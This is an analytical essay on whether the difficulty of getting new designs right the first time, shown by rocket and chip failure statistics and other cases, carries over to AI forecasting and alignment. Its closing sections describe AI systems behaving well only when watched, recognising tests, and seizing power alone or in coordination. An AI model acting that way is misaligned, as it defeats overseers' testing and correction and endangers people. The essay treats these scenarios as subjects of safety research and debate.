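# Engineering analogies in technology forecasting: does the difficulty of first-try design carry over to AI?

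## The argument from hard engineering to doubtful forecasts

In technology forecasting, an engineering analogy is an inference from how past machines behaved to how a future machine will behave. Engineers know that a new device, even a simple one, rarely works the first time. Some people conclude by analogy that theoretical predictions about far more complicated machines that nobody has built yet deserve little trust. Today this conclusion comes up most often in disputes about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at practically every intellectual task.

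Thomas Thwaites's attempt to make a toaster from raw materials illustrates how hard it can be to engineer even a cheap product. Thwaites, a design student in London, described the attempt in a radio interview, Science Friday's *Searching For Meaning In A Cheap Toaster* (2011). He took apart a shop toaster that had cost a few pounds and found about 400 pieces made of roughly 100 materials. He carried iron ore home from a mine in a suitcase and smelted it with a dustbin and a leaf blower, but the first lump shattered under the hammer. He also cooked plastic from potato starch, which cracked. After nine months he connected the finished toaster to 240 volts, and it warmed the bread for about five seconds before its heating element melted.

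Thwaites was copying a design that already worked, so the difficulty was in building it, not inventing it. An engineer with a new design faces both difficulties at once. First-try success here means that a new design does its job the first time anyone puts the complete system to real use, so a toaster that only warms bread would not count.

### The premises

People who argue from hard engineering tend to leave half of the argument unspoken. Written out, it runs as follows:

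1. Simple new designs usually fail at first.
2. Complex systems are harder to get right than simple ones.
3. Engineers succeed by iteration (building, testing, correcting and building again), not by theory.
4. A forecast about an unbuilt system is theory without iteration.
5. So such a forecast deserves distrust.

Even simple things can fail because a plan leaves out most of their details, and some of those details matter. John Salvatier's essay *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* gives the example of basement stairs, which are simple in outline but have many details that a builder discovers only while building them.

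Complexity alone is a poor guide to whether a design will work the first time. Complex systems seem bound to do worse because they have more particulars, and according to a maxim popular among software designers, a complex system that works has always grown out of a simple system that worked. But *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a forum post that is otherwise pessimistic about untested designs, concedes that an experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board with a good chance that it will work the first time. Chip makers have made each chip extremely predictable within its specification. Thwaites's toaster was far simpler, but he had to produce every material in it himself. Premise 2 therefore holds only when the engineer knows the parts of both systems equally well.

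*Intelligence is not Enough*, a conference talk by Bryan Cantrill (2023), illustrates the case for iteration. Cantrill co-founded Oxide, a start-up that designed its own server computer. The processor would not start, and it reset itself after 1.25 seconds every time. For weeks the engineers tried fixes, improving a power supply that was already good and wiring unused pins to ground one after another. The processor maker's own checking tool showed excellent power throughout. The engineers finally found a bug in the voltage regulator, which set the right voltage but never sent the processor the message confirming it.

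An end-to-end test runs the complete system under real conditions, unlike a simulation or a test of one part. Oxide's power supply had passed its test as a part, and the fault appeared only when the company tried to start the whole computer. Famous inventions seem to have gone more smoothly mainly because people remember one day out of many years. *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, makes this point about the Wright brothers, whose 1903 flight came in the middle of years of difficult work towards a commercially viable aeroplane.

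Still, "not by theory" is too strong. Theory got Oxide's computer close enough to working for its engineers to find the remaining faults.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which gets the least attention. A forecast that a particular rocket will reach orbit on its first launch depends on thousands of untried details. A forecast that no rocket will stay in a low orbit below a certain speed also concerns rockets nobody has built, but it rests on mechanics that people have tested for three centuries. Calling both forecasts "theory without iteration" obscures this important difference in how well their foundations have been tested.

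### The weakest form and the strongest

The weakest form of the argument is that, because simple devices fail at first, no theoretical prediction about a complex system deserves belief. This version needs all four premises to hold without exception. Complexity must always make things worse, theory must contribute next to nothing, and every forecast about an unbuilt machine must be of the rocket-launch kind. Even then, the premises would show only that such predictions are often wrong, not that they are never worth believing. This version also undermines itself, because "this complex system will fail when somebody first switches it on" is a theoretical prediction about a complex system, and it is the one that people who argue this way would like to make.

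The strongest form is narrower: a prediction about how an untested design will perform should be discounted by the measured failure rate of comparable first tries. A little arithmetic shows what the discount involves. Let p be the share of comparable first tries that succeeded. A forecaster starts from the odds p/(1 − p) and then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more often working designs produce the available evidence than failing designs do:

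odds of success = p/(1 − p) × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 comparable designs worked the first time, so the odds of success are 3 to 7. Suppose also that the new design has passed tests of its parts, and that 90% of working designs and 45% of failing ones pass these tests. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the odds to 6 to 7, or about a 46% chance of success. A designer who felt 90% sure should be only about half as confident.

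This calculation does not reduce the figure to zero. It also casts doubt only on predictions of success, since a low rate of first-try success makes predictions of failure fairly safe.

This version, the strongest form of the argument, needs premise 1 to give a measured rate instead of "usually", and it needs premise 4 to be true only in the sense that nobody has run an end-to-end test of the design. It doesn't need premises 2 and 3, because complexity matters only in deciding which past designs are comparable, and the failure rate would count whether or not a lack of iteration explained it. It does need a premise that isn't on the list, which is some reason to think that the new design is comparable to the old ones.

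A reference class is the set of past cases from which forecasters take a base rate. Often, forecasters disagree only about which class to use. For example, they could group Oxide's computer with circuit boards made from familiar chips, or with the first products of companies that write their own low-level software. These classes could give very different base rates, and facts about the computer alone don't determine which one to use.

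For AI the choice is harder still, and people often make it without noticing. Herb Ingram described the problem in a comment on *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (2023), a LessWrong post by johnswentworth and Lorell. Ingram wrote that most people assume AI developers need not get anything right the first time, because that attitude has "worked" for new technology so far. They also expect AI to arrive late and disappoint, because hyped technology usually does. Both views rest on guessed base rates for "technological development in general", a class so broad that Ingram expects it to give terribly inaccurate predictions. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who treats toasters as representative of all engineering.

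### The same premises, opposite conclusions

johnswentworth and Lorell wrote their post about a workshop exercise, in which participants get a single chance to catch a rolling ball in a cup, and they meant it as a metaphor for the problem of making advanced AI safe. A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that it would serve just as well as a metaphor for why an AI probably could not produce comprehensive nanotechnology at the first attempt. Neither reading misuses the exercise. The premises concern designers and untested designs, and leave open who the designer is.

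One use of this argument is to doubt that a superintelligent AI could invent decisive technology unaided. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that such an AI would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Understanding AI's review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, contrasts this guess with the book's early chapters, which argue that AI models are too complex for their makers to predict or control. The reviewer accepts that AI models are this complex, but answers that living things are also too complex to predict in full, so an AI designing them would have to run real experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. The dispute over nanotechnology depends on the same point.

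Cantrill goes further, using hard engineering to reject warnings of AI catastrophe altogether. He argues that an AI would have to engineer weapons to wipe out humanity, and that Oxide's engineers got through their crises with teamwork, resilience and curiosity as well as intelligence. He concludes that AI cannot engineer autonomously. He was speaking in 2023, before AI agents were widely used to write and debug software, and his conclusion has aged badly at least in software. Liron Shapira, a podcaster, rejected the whole argument in *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering* (2025). The Oxide stories are good evidence that building a new computer takes trials on the physical machine, but much weaker evidence that only people have the patience to carry them out.

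The argument can also be used for the opposite purpose, to doubt assurances that a superintelligent AI will be safe when its makers first switch it on. Yudkowsky compares the situation to that of a space probe that no mechanic can reach. He regards the first such AI as a critical try, meaning an attempt whose failure nobody can undo or follow with another attempt. On this view, developers who expect their safeguards to hold are predicting first-try success for a design that has never been tested end to end.

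A forecast of catastrophe combines two predictions about first tries, that the developers' safeguards will fail and that the AI's own plan for gaining power will work. Low rates of first-try success support the first prediction and count against the second. Anyone who accepts both therefore needs a reason to expect the AI to do better than its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind far above the human level would not share human limits. Anyone who expects the safeguards to hold and the AI's schemes to fail needs a reason too, and the usual one is that developers can practise on weaker models first. Either reason might be right, but neither follows from the difficulty of engineering, which both sides accept.

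### When an analogy is evidence

An argument by analogy starts from the fact that a source resembles a target in some known respects, and concludes that a further feature of the source probably belongs to the target too. This form alone doesn't guarantee that the inference is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do.

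The argument lacks a connection between the resemblance and the conclusion. The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal connection, meaning that the known similarities must be causally tied, in the source, to the feature that the argument carries over. She added that no essential property or cause in the source may be known to be absent from the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal condition slightly too strict, since a strong statistical association can sometimes be enough. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, suspected on that basis that metal points would attract lightning, and called for an experiment to test the idea.

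The analogy depends on whether the causes of first-try failure in ordinary engineering also operate in AI, not on whether an AI system and a toaster are both artefacts or both run on electricity. One cause is that parts affect each other in ways that testing each part alone doesn't reveal, as with Oxide's regulator. Another is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of testing or training and those of use. Oxide met this too. Its network card started up only some of the time, although cards of that kind had worked in other computers for 19 years. The card needed two reset signals. Conventional computers happened to send two because of old start-up software, which Oxide had left out of its design, so in those 19 years the card had never had to start with only one.

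Both causes can arise in AI. A model may behave well in every test its developers devise but differently in a situation they did not think of. Estimating how often that happens, and whether developers can recover afterwards, requires evidence about AI, not about network cards. Many analogies are meant only to show that an idea merits investigation, while others are meant to make it probable to some degree. *A causal approach to analogy* (Pietsch) similarly separates predictive analogies from merely conceptual ones. A shared cause is enough to make first-try failure in AI worth investigating. Justifying a numerical discount, as in the strongest form of the argument, also requires a failure rate from cases where those causes operate to a similar extent.

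### Two questions about AI

"Does the difficulty of engineering carry over to AI?" can mean two things, and the answers need not agree.

One question concerns AI model-building, which people do chiefly through training runs, computations that adjust a model's internal numbers to fit data or earn reward. People are the designers here, and failure means that the model is less capable than they hoped or behaves in ways they did not want. Nobody specifies the finished model piece by piece, the way Oxide's engineers specified their circuit boards. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as something engineers grew after failing to craft it. Examples such as toasters can't show whether growing a thing makes its first real use more or less hazardous.

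The other question is how far AI systems that design computers, drugs or weapons can use greater intelligence, faster calculation or better simulation in place of physical trials. Here, failure means that the AI's design does not work.

Evidence about whether developers can control an AI can easily be mistaken for evidence about what the AI could design, and vice versa. If developers can repeat a training run many times, that helps them correct a model, but it does not show that the model could design a working machine without a laboratory. Similarly, Cantrill's account of hardware problems that are hard to fix is relevant to whether AI could design physical things, but it is no reason to expect developers to get the behaviour they intended from a model. The reviewer at Understanding AI separates the two questions, and so can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that people will struggle to control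 what they train while doubting that the resulting AI could design new organisms in a week.

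## How often new designs work the first time

Premise 1 holds that simple new designs usually fail at first. The failure rate is hard to estimate because nobody counts failed designs for simple products such as toasters. The best records cover rockets and computer chips, which are far from simple. The only figure for a simple design is a rough count from the workshop exercise with the ball and the cup.

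### The ball and the cup

The organiser sets up a toy-car ramp on a table and shows participants a metal ball, which will roll down the ramp and off the edge. Participants must say how far from the ramp to place a cup on the floor so that the ball lands in it. johnswentworth and Lorell let them measure anything they like and test parts of the run, for example by rolling the ball down the ramp and stopping it at the bottom. But participants get only one full run, and the organisers discourage trials that cover much more than half of it.

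This looks like school physics. Suppose the ball starts at a height h above the end of the ramp, which is itself a height H above the floor. If all the energy of the descent goes into forward motion, the ball leaves the ramp at a speed v = √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It then falls for a time t = √(2H/g), so it lands at a distance

d = v × t = 2√(hH)

A careful participant accounts for the spin of the rolling ball. In a solid ball, spin takes two sevenths of the energy, which cuts the speed and distance by about 15%. In the post, a character named Alison, whose attempt johnswentworth considers roughly typical, makes this correction and checks her arithmetic but still misses the cup completely.

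The formula assumes a rigid ramp, but this ramp bends. Alison saw it bend but ignored the effect because she could not calculate it. Bending absorbs energy, which would slow the ball down. One commenter suspected instead that the ball slides down the steep top of the ramp rather than rolling, which would make it leave faster than the corrected formula predicts. The organisers aren't sure that the bending was the main problem.

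Some participants measure the ball's speed as it leaves the ramp instead of calculating it. They film the ball at the bottom of the ramp, count how many pixels it moves between frames, and convert this into a speed. They then only need to calculate the ball's fall through the air, and the textbook formula works for that.

In the comments on johnswentworth and Lorell's post, johnswentworth estimated the overall success rate at about 5 to 15% and attributed half of the successes to luck. One participant missed a factor of 2 in the simplest possible calculation and hit the cup because of the mistake. About half of those who estimated the speed from video succeeded, but this figure comes from memory and covers only about four cases. Two successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 93%. One group that failed had measured the speed but then averaged it with a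 calculated speed, as a compromise between two members who disagreed.

The ball lands in the same spot every time, so one full practice run would have shown almost anyone where to put the cup. The exercise is hard only because the rules forbid that run. The participants are also amateurs with about an hour, and some may have thought, as several readers of the post did at first, that the rules prohibited or discouraged measuring the exit speed. The low success rate therefore supports premise 1 for people who trust a textbook model without checking it, but it isn't a base rate for engineers.

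### Rockets from experienced developers

Rocket launches are better evidence because failures are hard to hide. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers the first two flights of new American rockets since 1980, counting only developers with at least five earlier successful launches. It reports 15 failures in 151 flights, or about 1 in 10, with a statistical uncertainty range of 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

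New designs usually work by these figures, but Cross and Vesely counted a rocket as new if it had a new engine, a different upper stage or a different arrangement of strap-on boosters. Their list includes nine versions of the Atlas 5. Many of the flights they counted used a new combination of parts that had mostly flown before.

Cross and Vesely then used the same flights to work out how often each kind of element had failed, and estimated the risk for a hypothetical new two-stage rocket from those rates.

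| Element | Failure probability of one | Number on the rocket | Probability that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (flight electronics and software) | 0.0132 | 1 | 0.0132 |
| First-stage liquid engine | 0.00985 | 3 | 0.0293 |
| Solid-fuel motor | 0.00621 | 2 | 0.0124 |
| Upper-stage liquid engine | 0.0203 | 2 | 0.0402 |
| Separation of the stages | 0.0136 | 1 | 0.0136 |
| Separation of the fairing (nose cover) | 0.0201 | 1 | 0.0201 |
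| Steering mechanism for an engine or motor | 0.00195 | 7 | 0.0136 |

If the elements fail independently, the rocket succeeds only when every one of them works. Its failure probability is therefore 1 − ∏(1 − p), where p stands for each figure in the last column and ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together:

1 − (0.9868 × 0.9707 × 0.9876 × 0.9598 × 0.9864 × 0.9799 × 0.9864) = 0.134

This is about 1 in 7.5, which is higher than the average of 1 in 10 because the imaginary rocket has more engines than most. The data don't support the precision of the decimals, since all seven rows are based on only 15 failures, and the figure for solid motors is based on just one.

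The estimated risk falls quickly with experience. It drops to 0.070 after one flight, 0.024 after five and 0.013, or 1 in 75, after ten. These later figures are not observed failure rates. Cross and Vesely assumed that all the earlier flights had succeeded, and their numbers closely follow the formula

failure probability after n successes ≈ 0.134 × 1.09 / (1.09 + n)

The starting estimate counts only about as much as one flight, so a few successes outweigh it. The analysis stops at ten flights because failures in the flight records became rarer up to about the tenth flight and were roughly random after that.

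Formal risk models had predicted much lower failure rates for early flights. In the standard method, probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the ways a system can fail, give each a probability and combine the probabilities. According to Cross and Vesely, these models usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and flying have exposed many of its faults. They leave out or underestimate design errors, poor quality control, faulty installation and the effects of the environment. They also miss linked failures that persist because nobody has tested the whole system enough. An average rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as its mature version is.

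The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, found the same bias in estimates built up from the reliability of subsystems. Its launch safety handbook gives the example of an invented rocket, the Glob-6. An analysis of the rocket's subsystems puts the chance of failure below 5%, but an estimate based on comparable first launches by new developers puts it at about 75%. Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed databases of past launch failures and traced most of them to human mistakes, not to unreliable components. A risk model can therefore have accurate data on every component and still be far too optimistic. Cross and Vesely also combine the failure rates of parts, but they take those rates from early flights, so the rates already include failures caused by designers' and installers' mistakes.

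### Brand-new rockets and new companies

Brand-new rockets fail far more often on their first flights than new versions of existing rockets, which make up most of Cross and Vesely's list. In *Our rockets always blow up*, Day (2006) counted the first orbital attempt of every rocket family since Sputnik and found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures. Day was correcting a popular belief that most new rockets fail the first time, but only slightly more than half succeeded.

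Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) concluded that first flights of brand-new rockets were becoming more reliable. It listed 11 failures in 22 such flights since 1990, but only three in the ten since 2000. A later count from the same database, in Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, shows that the improvement did not last. Between 2010 and March 2025, 18 of 40 brand-new rockets failed on their first flights. That is 45%, close to the rate in Day's count of all rocket families since 1957.

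This steady average combines developers with very different failure rates. In the FAA's study of first launches worldwide from 1980 to 2008, developers who had never put a rocket into orbit failed in 13 of 16 attempts (81%), while those who had done so at least once failed in 7 of 24 (29%). Together they failed in half of their attempts, so a forecaster who used the overall average would be badly wrong about both groups.

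New rocket companies still often fail on their first orbital launch. In Slingshot's list, Electron, Firefly Alpha, LauncherOne, RS-1, Terran 1 and Spectrum were each a private company's first orbital rocket, and all six failed on their first flights. Gilmour Space, an Australian newcomer in Kulu (2025)'s survey of small rockets, also failed on its first attempt, a few months after Spectrum. One exception is New Glenn, from the American company Blue Origin, which reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025, though The Space Review (2026) reported that its third launch failed. New rockets from experienced developers have also failed on their first flights, including Japan's H3.

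For comparison, Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* record 330 orbital launch attempts in 2025, of which 321 reached orbit. Fewer than 3% failed, so the first flight of a new rocket design has been around 16 times as likely to fail as an ordinary launch.

Slingshot's list also shows failures falling to 7 in 26 on second flights and 1 in 18 on third flights. Some of this improvement comes from engineers correcting faults, and some from companies abandoning designs, which removes them from the later figures. Relativity Space, for instance, cancelled Terran 1 after its only flight.

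### Chips

Chip makers print circuits on silicon using a set of templates called masks. If the first chips have a serious fault, engineers correct the design and order another version, known as a respin. First-silicon success means the first version is good enough to go into production.

Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group survey engineers every two years about how often new chip designs work the first time they are made. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) reports a first-silicon success rate of only 5%, down from 14.4% in 2024. The rate had been about 30% for two decades before falling to 24% in 2022, according to *Part 12* of Siemens' series of articles on the 2022 survey.

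Part of this decline may come from a change in who answers the survey. Until 2022 the organisers recruited engineers from industry lists, which included members of Siemens's own training site. Since 2024 they have used a commercial sample provider that screens people for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns that results from before and after the switch are not strictly comparable. The drop from 24% to 14.4% is therefore hard to interpret.

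The fall from 14.4% to 5% is more convincing, because both surveys recruited participants in the same way. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 320 participants who worked on chips of this kind, which gives the 5% result a margin of error from about 3% to 8%. But an unusually large share of them worked on processors and AI accelerators, so harder projects may explain part of the fall. Foster declines to attribute it to any single cause.

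Siemens also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells tools for verification, which means checking a design before manufacture, and a low success rate is a good reason to buy them. Foster's article *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* ends by recommending a Siemens product. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check them as easily as they can check whether a rocket reached orbit.

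Even if 5% is accurate, it does not mean that 95% of chip projects fail, because a respin is a correction. Siemens' *Part 2* notes that in the past most successful designs went into production on the second version. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes an industry executive who says that some large chip makers plan for as many as four respins. A chip may run most of its software and still need a respin because it draws too much power or one of its signals arrives late. A rocket with a comparable defect might well reach orbit and count as a success. The 5% figure for chips and the 55% figure for brand-new rockets therefore measure different things and don't show that chips are harder to design than rockets.

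### Two bombs that worked the first time

The atomic bomb is a well-known case of first-try success, which johnswentworth raised in the discussion of the workshop. One of the two designs from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it could sustain a chain reaction. This required many detonators to fire at almost exactly the same moment. The first complete device of this type worked when the project's scientists set it off in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

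The other design fired one piece of uranium into another along a gun barrel. Nobody had exploded a bomb of this design before the United States dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later.

Both successes relied on tests as well as theory. Richard Korzekwa, commenting on johnswentworth and Lorell's post, pointed out that a full rehearsal before Trinity used another material in place of the plutonium to test whether the explosives would compress it enough. For the uranium bomb, engineers could fire the gun with uranium that would not explode, while physicists separately measured how close smaller amounts of the explosive kind came to a chain reaction. These tests covered most of what had to happen, and theory was needed only for the rest. Participants who measure the ball's exit speed and calculate only its fall use the same method.

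The plutonium bomb also tolerated less error than the gun. A single bad detonator could ruin it, whereas the gun did not need such precise timing. The scientists were confident enough in the gun to skip a full test, and they had too little enriched uranium for one anyway.

These successes show that a new and complicated device can work the first time when its designers test the parts well, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. If each bomb had only an even chance of working, both would still have worked one time in four. People also remember them because they worked, and they came from one of the best-funded engineering projects in history. Later bombs did not always perform as predicted. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times its predicted power.

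### What moves the rate

The novelty of a rocket's design makes a large difference to how often it fails. Experienced developers' rockets failed on about 10% of early flights when most were variants of earlier rockets, but on 29% of first flights when they were largely new. The 10% figure includes second flights, but this accounts for little of the gap, because Cross and Vesely saw similar failure histories in first and second flights. They also estimated that reusing proven parts would lower the imaginary rocket's risk on its first flight from 0.134 to 0.090, if the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and the steering for both had the equivalent of five flights behind them.

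The developer's experience matters at least as much, and the FAA considers it the dominant factor in the reliability of a new rocket. Foster reports a similar pattern in chips, where carmakers and other companies that used to buy their chips do especially badly when they start designing their own. Part of the apparent effect of experience may come from other advantages, such as money, better suppliers or a government customer who insists on more tests, and the launch counts can't separate these effects.

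Complexity has a weaker effect than premise 2 suggests. In the 2014 chip survey, 34% of the largest designs succeeded with their first silicon, compared with 27% of the smallest, a statistically significant difference that Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015) called startling. The same pattern appeared two years later. It may be because teams working on small chips used fewer of the established verification methods and had fewer verification engineers per designer. Among rockets, the Space Shuttle and the Delta II were extremely complex but comparatively reliable, and The Aerospace Corporation (2019) found that medium-sized rockets had done better than both small and large ones.

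Testing the parts helps, but it is uncertain how much. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) reported more first-silicon success among chip projects that used more verification methods, but companies that test thoroughly are probably also better at design. The benefit is clearer in some cases, such as when a fuel tank for Rocket Lab's new Neutron rocket ruptured during a test in January 2026. Payload's *Neutron's First Launch Slips to Q4* (2026) reported a delay of several months, but losing the rocket in flight would have been much worse.

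Faults that arise between parts are harder to catch this way. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which every block is correct and the software starts up in simulation, but the finished product fails under real operating conditions. A forecaster can also count the same tests twice. Companies that lost a rocket on its first flight had normally fired its engines on the ground beforehand, so the historical failure rate already includes the benefit of engine tests. For a new rocket that has passed the same tests, the likelihood ratio in the formula for the odds of success is therefore close to 1. To raise the odds much above the base rate, a forecaster needs evidence that the new design was tested better than comparable designs were.

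The evidence on margins is thinner, because none of these counts measured them. Day argues that rockets tolerate so few mistakes because their margins are small. An aeroplane that loses an engine can glide to a landing, but a rocket that loses one crashes. The uranium bomb and the workshop also suggest that margins matter, since a wider cup in the workshop would have caught more balls. It seems safe to say that a design with more room for error survives more of its designers' mistakes, but not how much a given increase in margin helps.

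First-try success also depends on how hard the designers try for it. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance for launch companies, notes that developers who prefer to fail fast and learn lose more of their early rockets than those who try to remove weaknesses before launch. Chip makers who budget for four respins have less reason to perfect the first version. The same may be true of programmable chips, whose logic engineers can rewrite after manufacture. In 2022, only 16% of those projects went into production without a significant bug. A low success rate may therefore mean that the task is hard, or only that failing cost less than preparing more. A rate from such an industry is likely to be somewhat too pessimistic for a project that has to work the first time, provided that the project's developers do prepare more thoroughly.

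## What it means to have only one try

Chip makers can order a respin, and a rocket company that still has money can launch again. People who warn about superintelligence often say that humanity will get only one try at aligning it, which means giving it the goals its developers intended. Their listeners can take this in three ways:

- Nobody can run experiments beforehand.
- People can run experiments, but only under conditions that differ from real use.
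- Nobody can try again after a failure.

The engineers of the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere, ran many experiments but had only one try at the mission itself. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the physicist Steven Byrnes (2026) describes how former colleagues built one of the probe's components. They could test it against radiation and heat on Earth, but not in space, let alone near the sun. The component worked there, as it had to, because nobody could reach it to repair it.

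Engineers can get a second chance even when their tests were unrealistic. Oxide's network card failed under conditions that its earlier use had not included, but the engineers could find the fault and restart the computer. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes the reverse case in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Suppose astronauts fly in a space capsule identical to ten others that have made the same trip safely. The earlier flights are almost perfect tests, yet a failure would still kill the crew. Kokotajlo concludes that being a first try is a matter of degree, which depends on how much an attempt differs from everything before it, and that it is separate from being a critical try.

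### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's essay argues that nobody gets a second try at artificial superintelligence (ASI). He complains that AI researchers instead keep answering a claim he denies ever making, that experiments beforehand are impossible or useless. The essay's main evidence is three historical cases.

The Viking 1 lander worked on the surface of Mars for six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. Its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio so that they could deal with faults of this kind. In November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates, and NASA never regained contact.

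Yudkowsky compares the software updates to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up without making it weightless. Updates let engineers fix some faults from Earth, but they still couldn't reach the lander, so a fault in the update mechanism left them no way to repair it. The case is weak evidence about first tries, since the lander had already worked for six years. It is better evidence about plans for correcting an AI after release, because an AI's mistakes could also disable the means of correction.

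Mars Observer cost $813 million and launched in 1992 after almost eight years of preparation. NASA lost contact with it 330 days into the flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of leakage in zero gravity.

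Yudkowsky thinks all this knowledge helped a great deal and is why the mission almost worked, but it still was not enough. This is a fair description of one mission. However, he chose one that failed, and the Parker Solar Probe succeeded despite a similar gap between testing and use. Three chosen disasters can't give a failure rate because, unlike launch statistics, they leave out the successes.

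The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. French commanders had learned from the First World War, and the forts had underground railways and air conditioning. They left the forested Ardennes more lightly defended, expecting an army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to respond. In 1940 German forces came through faster, under air cover, and France fell.

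Yudkowsky uses this case to answer people who say that AI developers will get many tries because they will train many models. France also got many tries at fighting German soldiers, and could lose any one battle without losing the war. But it could not lose the war and then rebuild its defences. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that the whole is recoverable because its parts are. For example, a company can redesign a shoe many times, but usually runs out of money before it can relaunch itself as often.

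In reply, Byrnes pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Having only one try therefore doesn't by itself make failure likely, because the difficulty of the task also matters. Byrnes considers winning a war easier in one respect than space travel, since an army only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent, but he agrees with Yudkowsky that aligning a superintelligence is very hard. An AI that tries to seize power may also have only one try, because people who caught it could shut it down.

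### From space probes to AI

Yudkowsky argues that AI developers get no second chance and that their tests are unrealistic. They can safely experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on what they have learned when an AI is strong enough to do so. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. A would-be thief can work out that ten dollars isn't worth stealing and a billion is, so the small loan reveals little.

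An AI, unlike a valve, might behave well because an engineer is watching it. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is 1 in every test and 0 whenever astronauts are aboard. Much of the software depends on this variable, and nobody can read the code. The capsule could pass any number of tests and still fail on its first real flight. An AI that can recognise tests would pose the same problem.

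In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with engineering projects such as space probes and nuclear reactors. They call "the gap between before and after" the central difficulty, where "before" means that the AI is too weak to resist correction and "after" means that it could kill everyone if it tried. Steven Adler's review notes that a probe differs from a superintelligence in that losing one is final for the mission but not for humanity. The space agency can try again with a few years' work and hundreds of millions of dollars.

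Physicists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reactor's chain reaction grows out of control, but, as Adler points out, nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI. Even for reactors, knowing the physics was not always enough. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had calculated how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the same conditions in which one later did. The manuals prohibited those conditions, but the control system did not display the value that operators needed to avoid them.

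### Whether there has to be a critical try

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues that having a "first critical try" is not worrying in itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since someone fatally poisoned by it could not learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is extremely unlikely. Similarly, a small experiment near a supervolcano would be a critical try for humanity if it could trigger an eruption, but this would matter only if there were a real chance of an eruption.

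Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They do it by practising where less is at stake until they have learned enough to be confident. Even if AI developers cannot retry, they may or may not be able to practise this way first.

For Carlsmith, the critical moment comes when AI systems first become able to disempower humanity if they choose to. From then on, safety depends on what the systems want and no longer on what they can do. This could happen in several ways:

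- One AI could take over without help from others.
- A group of AIs could take over by coordinating.
- Many AIs could seek power separately but at around the same time, so that people lose control overall.
- Many AIs could do so over a longer period, without people managing to correct them.

Carlsmith thinks people might prevent any single AI from being able to take over by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Preventing a group from being able to take over is harder, because people would probably rely on some AIs to restrain others, and all of them might cooperate with each other. Cutting off communication between the AIs could help. It would help less against AIs that act separately, since a war or the sight of one AI rebelling might prompt them all to seek power at once. If they acted months apart, people would have more time to deal with each one.

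On this analysis, the number of critical tries depends partly on how people choose to deploy AI, and there could be several. Kokotajlo expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so alignment could fail at more than one step.

Kokotajlo guesses that a single critical try, made with only the usual optimism people have about their own projects, would fail about one time in three. If two such tries were independent, like the rocket parts in Cross and Vesely's estimate, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9, or about 56%. But the tries may not be independent. If the same flaw decided both, success on the first would mean success on the second, and the chance of at least one failure would stay at one in three.

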